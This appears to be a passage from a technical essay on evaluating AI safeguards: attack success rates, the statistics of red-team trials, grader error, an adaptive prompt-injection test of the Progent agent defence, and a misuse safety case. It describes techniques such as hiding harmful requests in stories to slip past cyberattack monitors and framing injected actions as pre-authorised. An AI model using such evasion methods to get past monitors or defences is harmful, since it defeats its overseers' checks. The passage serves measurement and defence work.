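Letting an attacker revise its attempts does not always produce a much stronger attack. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors that flag requests for help with cyberattacks. Some were probes, like the one in Anthropic's final filter system, and others were Gemini models instructed to classify each request.

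To test the monitors, the researchers first built an attacker that repeatedly rewrote each harmful request, using feedback on whether the last version had worked. This attacker was not significantly better than asking Gemini 2.5 Pro once to hide the request in a story, so they used the simpler method. A second model checked that the rewritten requests still led to harmful answers. The table gives the share of harmful requests that three of the monitors missed.

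| Monitor | Plain requests (%) | Published jailbreaks (%) | Requests hidden in a story (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The probe selected for further tests | 8.6 | 2.4 | 42.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6 | 8.7 | 20.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.0 | 10.6 | 33.9 |

Published jailbreaks made harmful requests easier for the probe to catch, perhaps because the disguises themselves are suspicious. Testing the probe only with those jailbreaks would have put its miss rate at 2.4 per cent, but a single rewrite by a capable model raised it to 42.5 per cent. These miss rates are not attack success rates for the whole system, because the guarded model may refuse a request that the probe misses.

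Kramár and colleagues call the rewritten set "Adaptive Red Teaming", but the final version was a single attempt without feedback. Readers therefore need to check what an attacker did, since they may not be able to infer it from a test's name.

Jain and colleagues' attackers gained much more from feedback, possibly because their first attempts almost never worked, so they had more to learn from failure. Against the probe, a single rewrite already succeeded two times in five. The two studies also used different tasks, models and measures of success, so comparing them doesn't show when feedback helps.

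### Hours and money

When people attack a system, researchers usually measure effort in hours, such as the 1,700 hours of attacks on Anthropic's final filter system. Hours include the time spent thinking between attempts, which a count of queries misses. But 1,700 hours could mean 170 people working ten hours each or one expert working full time for about ten months. The expert can learn from months of failures, while each of the 170 may repeat the same early mistakes. A useful report therefore gives the hours per person and the participants' experience as well as the total.

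For automated attacks, dividing total effort by the number of successes gives a rough measure of the effort needed per success. Jain and colleagues estimate that their 945 battles used about 110 million prompt tokens and 104 hours of running time. With 108 successes, that is about a million tokens and one hour per success.

A determined attacker cares more about the cost of continuing. In rounds 11 to 15, the attackers won about 0.5 per cent of the remaining battles per round. At that rate, another round is worthwhile if a success is worth more than about 200 times the cost of the round. This estimate also averages over very different goals. The attackers won 30 of 45 battles in a scenario about customer-support tickets but none in six others. For those six, the data show the cost of 45 failed battles each, but not the cost of a success.

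## What can be concluded from a measured attack success rate?

A measured ASR can miss the true worst case for two reasons. The test may have had too few trials, which causes sampling error, or the attack may have been weaker than the best one in the class, which causes search error:

$$\sup_{a'} \mathrm{ASR}(d,a') - \widehat{\mathrm{ASR}} = \underbrace{\sup_{a'} \mathrm{ASR}(d,a') - \mathrm{ASR}(d,a)}_{\text{search error}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{ASR}(d,a) - \widehat{\mathrm{ASR}}}_{\text{sampling error}}$$

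Here *a* is the attack that the researchers ran, and $\widehat{\mathrm{ASR}}$ is the share of trials in which it succeeded. Standard statistical methods can bound the sampling error, but the trials give no useful upper bound on the search error, which is never negative.

### No successes in 300 trials

Suppose an attack fails in all 300 independent trials. If its true success rate were 1 per cent, the chance of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9 per cent. We can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 1 per cent. After *n* failures and no successes, this upper limit is roughly 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

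The confidence limit applies only to the attack tested, on tasks from the same source. In the invented table of four defences, the static attacker succeeds against the filter 2 per cent of the time and the fully informed attacker 90 per cent. Two successes in 100 trials of the static attack give a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.2 to 7 per cent. A million trials at the same observed rate would narrow the interval to between 1.97 and 2.03 per cent, but the search error, the gap between the two attackers' success rates, would still be 88 points. More trials give a more precise estimate of the tested attack's success rate, but narrowing the remaining gap requires a stronger attack or a certificate.

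The trials also have to be independent, but test prompts often come from a few templates. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) uses a standard correction that divides the number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, 300 prompts are equivalent to about 88 independent ones. If none of the attacks succeeds, the upper limit on the success rate is then roughly 3 per cent instead of 1 per cent.

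### The evidential ceiling

Kaur also asks how much a clean result should change someone's mind. Suppose a model produces harmful output either at a rate *p* or at a lower, acceptable rate *rp*. If *n* independent prompts produce no harm, the odds in favour of the higher rate change by a factor of

$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-p}{1-rp}\right)^{n}.$$

With 520 prompts and *r* = 0.5, this factor is 0.07 when *p* is 1 per cent, so even odds fall to about 1 to 14. When *p* is 0.1 per cent, the factor is 0.77 and the odds change little.

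The evidential ceiling is the largest change in the odds that any single result can produce within a testing budget. For a fixed benchmark, the strongest evidence of safety is a clean result on as many prompts as the budget allows, $N_{\max}$. If the tester wants the odds to fall by at least a factor τ, this is possible only when the harm rate exceeds about

$$p_{\min} \approx \frac{-\ln \tau}{N_{\max}(1-r)}.$$

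With a budget of 100,000 prompts, *r* = 0.5 and τ = 0.5, the boundary is 1.4 × 10⁻⁵, or about 1 harmful output in 72,000. Below that rate, a clean run of 100,000 prompts reduces the odds by less than half. Kaur does not claim that any particular kind of harm is this rare, because reliable base rates do not exist.

The paper also finds that when the harm rate *p* is 1 per cent, a clean result on 520 prompts is stronger evidence than a single harmful output. A model with that rate would produce about five harmful outputs, so seeing only one also favours the lower rate. A single harmful output is evidence of danger only when *p* is below about 0.27 per cent, and it is stronger evidence than a clean result only when *p* is below 0.13 per cent.

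Kaur applies these calculations to eight test suites, four of which are in the next table. The last column gives the chance of detecting the difference between a model with a 1 per cent harm rate and one with half that rate.

| Suite | Prompts | Chance of a clean result if the harm rate is 1% (%) | If it is 0.1% (%) | Chance of detecting a halving (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 8.1 | 77.9 | 14.9 |
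| HarmBench | 400 | 1.8 | 67.0 | 18.7 |
| AdvBench | 520 | 0.5 | 59.4 | 22.6 |
| SafetyBench | 2,100 | 0.0 | 12.2 | 59.3 |

If a model's harm rate is 1 per cent, a suite needs at least 299 prompts to keep the chance of seeing no harmful responses below 5 per cent. Seven of the eight suites are that large. At a harm rate of 0.1 per cent, a suite needs 2,995 prompts, and none has that many. Comparing two models takes about 3,700 prompts per model for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent.

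The audit concerns only size. Kaur assumes the harm rates. Two of the suites do not measure resistance to attack, since XSTest's safe prompts measure wrongful refusals and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test.

### Does an adaptive attack count as one trial?

An adaptive attacker's queries are not independent, because each depends on the replies to earlier ones. Kaur therefore counts a whole campaign as a single trial. If an expert sends 300 queries, learns from each reply and never succeeds, the result is one failure in one trial. At 95 per cent confidence, this shows only that such a campaign succeeds less than 95 per cent of the time. Lowering that upper bound below 10 per cent requires 29 campaigns that all fail, each starting afresh with no shared notes.

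A single campaign can still be strong evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that it would succeed 90 per cent of the time against an unsafe system and 10 per cent against an acceptable one. One failure then divides the odds that the system is unsafe by nine. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts without a harmful response to provide the same evidence that the harm rate is 0.05 per cent rather than 0.1 per cent. If the campaign would instead succeed 85 per cent of the time against acceptable systems, a failure would reduce the odds by only a third. The strength of the evidence from a failed campaign therefore depends on its success rates against both unsafe and acceptable systems.

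Kaur recommends estimating the first rate by running the campaign on a model known to be unsafe. Search error can make this estimate misleading, because a campaign that breaks the known model 90 per cent of the time may almost never find a different weakness in the system under test. The tester would then treat the campaign's failure as strong evidence of safety when it provides almost none.

Kaur accepts that the boundary would move if an adaptive method could detect rare harms with fewer trials than the 1/*p* rule implies. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) reduce the number of samples needed for a fixed query. They alter the model's internal signals to make harmful answers more common, then weight each answer by how likely the original model was to produce it compared with the altered one, so an answer that the altered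 model gives 1,000 times as often counts as a thousandth of an answer. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000, although 500 ordinary samples would usually contain no harmful answer.

This method does not yet support stronger conclusions about attackers, because it estimates how often one query produces harm and does not search for a more dangerous query. Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording could change the probability by several orders of magnitude. They also checked their estimates against only 10,000 ordinary samples per query, too few to confirm rates near 1 in 100,000. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, estimated probabilities over a specified distribution of inputs, but an attacker can choose inputs that this distribution almost never produces.

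### When two success rates are comparable

Comparing two rates can be misleading even when both are precise. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) set two conditions that together make a comparison meaningful. The two rates must estimate comparable quantities, and each rate must be a valid measurement of its quantity. To define the quantity, researchers have to specify what counts as success, the attacker's goals, the conditions of the attack, and how they combine several attempts into one result.

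Differences in the number of attempts alone can reverse a conclusion. Huang and colleagues reported that their method, which varies the settings for generating text, succeeded on 89 per cent of prompts against Llama 2 13B, compared with 31 per cent for the gradient attack GCG. But they drew 392 answers per prompt for their own method and chose the most promising, while they drew only one per prompt for GCG. A prompt that works 1 per cent of the time has a 98 per cent chance of working at least once in 392 attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues repeated plain harmful requests 50 times on the smaller Llama 2 7B, at a setting that makes answers more random. This succeeded on 83 per cent of requests, close to the 88 per cent that another study had reported for its best jailbreak, though the two studies used different graders.

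The goals can differ too. That study had reported high success rates for prompts that supposedly broke companies' usage policies, but one of the prompts asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of ten prompts about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for one, would not violate it for two, and was borderline for the other seven, so a model that answers such prompts is not necessarily unsafe.

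Graders can make equally safe systems look different. If α is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

$$\mathrm{TPR} \times \alpha + \mathrm{FPR} \times (1-\alpha),$$

where TPR is the share of real successes that the grader recognises and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed half the time against both systems and the grader is 80 per cent accurate on each.

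| | Real successes recognised (%) | Failures counted as successes (%) | Measured ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 76 | 16 | 46 |
| System B | 90 | 30 | 60 |

If people check a sample of answers from each system, the tester can estimate both error rates and solve for α. A single accuracy figure is not enough because it is the same in both rows.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) had people label 6,642 answers that one automatic judge had classed as harmful. By the paper's counts, only 1,437 were harmful. On a balanced selection, four other judges did little better than chance on average. The first judge had already filtered out obvious refusals, so judges would be more accurate on all answers together. The results still matter greatly for attacks that make many attempts, because the judge could misclassify the answer to any one of them.

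Angell and colleagues used the same type of judge. It flagged a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B for 1.6 per cent of 313 requests when each was asked once, and for 74.0 per cent when each was sampled 10,000 times. If the judge wrongly flagged just 1 harmless answer in 10,000, errors alone would produce at least one flagged answer for 63 per cent of requests over that many samples. Human checks of the flagged answers would show how much of the increase is real.

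*When Scanners Lie* (2026) found that uncertainty from the grader depended mainly on the type of attack and hardly at all on the target model. That would make comparisons between models more reliable than comparisons between attacks. But a tester still needs to check the grader on each model. Graders often mistook Claude 2.1's way of refusing for compliance, for example.

Testers can compare two defences using a different attack on each, because each defence faces its own worst attacker. The comparison is valid if the attackers' goals, access and budget are the same for both defences, and so is the rule for counting success.

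### The adaptive test of Progent

Progent is a defence for agents that checks each tool call against rules about which tools and arguments are allowed. Ordinary software does the checking, but a language model can write the rules and update them as the agent reads new data. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) identifies these updates as a possible weakness. The defence still relies on a model to filter out malicious instructions, although an attacker has to fool the model twice, once when it decides whether to update the rules and once when it writes the update.

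*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* targets this weakness. Its adaptive injection presents the malicious action as a routine step that someone has already authorised, so that the model will change the rules to allow it. The agent and the rule-writing model were both Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers paired eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo groups with every injection goal in the same group, and ran the whole test three times.

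| Tasks | ASR, no defence, standard attack (%) | ASR, Progent, standard (%) | ASR, Progent, adaptive (%) | User tasks completed under standard attack, no defence (%) | With Progent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0 | 1.9 | 3.7 | 31.9 | 31.9 |
| Slack | 58.3 | 10.8 | 4.2 | 47.5 | 20.8 |
| Workspace | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 56.3 | 28.5 |
| Average | 25.8 | 4.2 | 2.6 | 45.2 | 27.1 |

The average for the adaptive attack varied by only 0.04 points between runs, but every run used the same tasks, so this is weak evidence that sampling error is small. The Slack figures are consistent with about 40 cases per run, so the fall from 10.8 to 4.2 per cent is a change from about four successes to two.

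An attacker who knows about Progent could still use the standard attack, so the worst-case success rate for that attacker is at least the standard result. Using the more successful of the two attacks on each group gives an average of 4.8 per cent. This is a tighter lower bound on the worst case than 2.6 per cent, and it means the adaptive attack was not the strongest available.

The low rate could mean that Progent is hard to beat or that the attack was weak. Progent's final check does not depend on persuasion, so an attacker has to get the rules changed or reach the goal with actions that are already allowed. As for the attack, the researchers suspect that presenting the action as routine also made the injection less forceful, so the agent itself obeyed it less often.

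The first step in separating these explanations is to run the adaptive attack on the undefended agent, which the test did not do. If the attack succeeds there about 26 per cent of the time, as the standard attack does, Progent is stopping most of the attempts that would otherwise succeed. If it succeeds only 3 per cent of the time, almost all the attempts would fail even without Progent.

The next step is to plant a weakness and see whether the attack finds it. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues did this for image classifiers in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022). They kept most of each network but retrained its last layer so that a successful attack was certain to exist for every image tested. They then ran the attack from each defence's original evaluation. For 11 of 13 published defences, that attack failed the test, so its failure against the real defence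 had provided little evidence of robustness.

The researchers could replace the model that updates Progent's rules with one that accepts any claim of prior authorisation. If the adaptive attack still fails, it is too weak to test Progent. If it succeeds against the weakened version and fails against the real one, the real updates are stopping this kind of deception. Other attacks could still work, so the researchers would also need to search for them with a large budget, including attacks that use only permitted tools.

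Progent's drawbacks are clearer than its worst-case security. It needed about 15 times as many model calls per task, and completion of user tasks on Slack fell from 47.5 to 20.8 per cent. On Workspace, completion fell by almost half even though no attack succeeded with or without the defence, so Progent was probably obstructing the users' own work. But all these rates come from sessions under attack, so they do not measure benign loss as the constrained problem defines it.

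### From red-team effort to a risk estimate

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system's risk is below a stated level. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could base one on the time attackers need. The attackers it considers are novices with less than $30,000 who want an AI assistant's help to cause large-scale harm.

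The developer pays a red team to try to get past the safeguards and obtain answers to a representative set of harmful requests. Each member's results give a curve of requests answered against time spent. A separate test estimates how much time account bans would add. The developer then combines the curves and extends them into a smooth trend, *E*(*r*), the time needed to get past the safeguards for *r* requests.

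Suppose a novice could use *Q* answers a day. Without safeguards, *r* answers take *r*/*Q* days. With them, the same progress takes longer:

$$p_{\text{post}}\big(r/Q + E(r)\big) = p_{\text{pre}}(r/Q),$$

where *p* is the chance of causing the harm after a given time, with and without the safeguards. The risk that the assistant adds is

$$aD \int_0^\infty \big[\,p_{\text{post}}(t) - p_{\text{none}}(t)\,\big] f_T(t)\, dt .$$

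Here *a* is the number of attempts per year, *D* the damage from a success, $p_{\text{none}}$ the chance of success without the assistant, and $f_T$ the distribution of how long novices persist. (The paper prints $p_{\text{pre}}$ in place of $p_{\text{none}}$ in one formula, but its definitions call for the latter.)

In an invented example, ten novices a year each need 60 answers from the assistant and can use two a day. Anyone who gets all 60 has a 10 per cent chance of success. Without safeguards this takes 30 days, and half of the novices persist that long, so the expected number of successes is 0.5 per year. If safeguards add a day per answer, it takes 90 days, and if only 5 per cent persist that long, expected successes fall to 0.05 per year. The developer subtracts the 0.02 successes expected without the assistant, multiplies the remaining 0.03 by *D*, and compares the result with the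 acceptable risk.

This estimate extrapolates beyond the attackers tested. Suppose someone outside the red team publishes a universal jailbreak that reduces the extra time to a tenth of a day per answer. The work then takes 36 days, and if 40 per cent of novices persist that long, the added successes rise from 0.03 to 0.38 per year. Clymer and colleagues argue that red-team members should be more capable than the average novice. This reasonably guards against underestimating novices who work alone, but not against underestimating those who copy the methods of the best attacker anywhere.

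Clymer and colleagues propose continuing to test after release, letting the red team buy jailbreaks on black markets, and strengthening the safeguards or restricting access within a month if the risk is rising. In their example simulation, the risk crossed the threshold three months after a universal jailbreak appeared. This approach works only for harms that take a long time to prepare, and they leave faster ones as an open problem. They also describe their model as a toy with highly uncertain parameters. It helps identify which assumptions matter most, but a red team's failure can be used to bound the risk only if nobody outside the team finds and shares a much faster method.

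### What a report has to state

For a measured ASR to be usable, a report has to state at least five things.

| Item | What to state | What the Progent test provides |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker class | Goal, knowledge, access and what the attacker can change | An attacker who knows the defence and controls text that the agent reads |
| Effort | Attempts per target, number of separate campaigns, and computing or expert time | One handwritten template, with three repeats of the same cases |
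| Feedback | What the attacker sees and whether the attack changes in response | No revision of the template during the test |
| Grader | The definition of success and the grader's error rates for each system and attack | A program that checks whether the injected goal was carried out |
| Benign loss | Performance on attack-free tasks, with and without the same defence | Only completion rates under attack |

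A single attack success rate is not enough to describe how success depends on the attacker's effort. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* quotes Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding environments, where prompt injections succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time with one attempt and 63.0 per cent with a hundred.

The report should also give the exact number of successes and trials and state whether a trial is a prompt, an answer or a campaign. In nine public reports on leading models, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with both numbers. That rate, in Anthropic's report on Claude 2, was 4 harmful cases among 328 prompts. But Anthropic had drawn five answers per prompt and did not say how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful, so readers cannot work out how often a user would receive a harmful answer.
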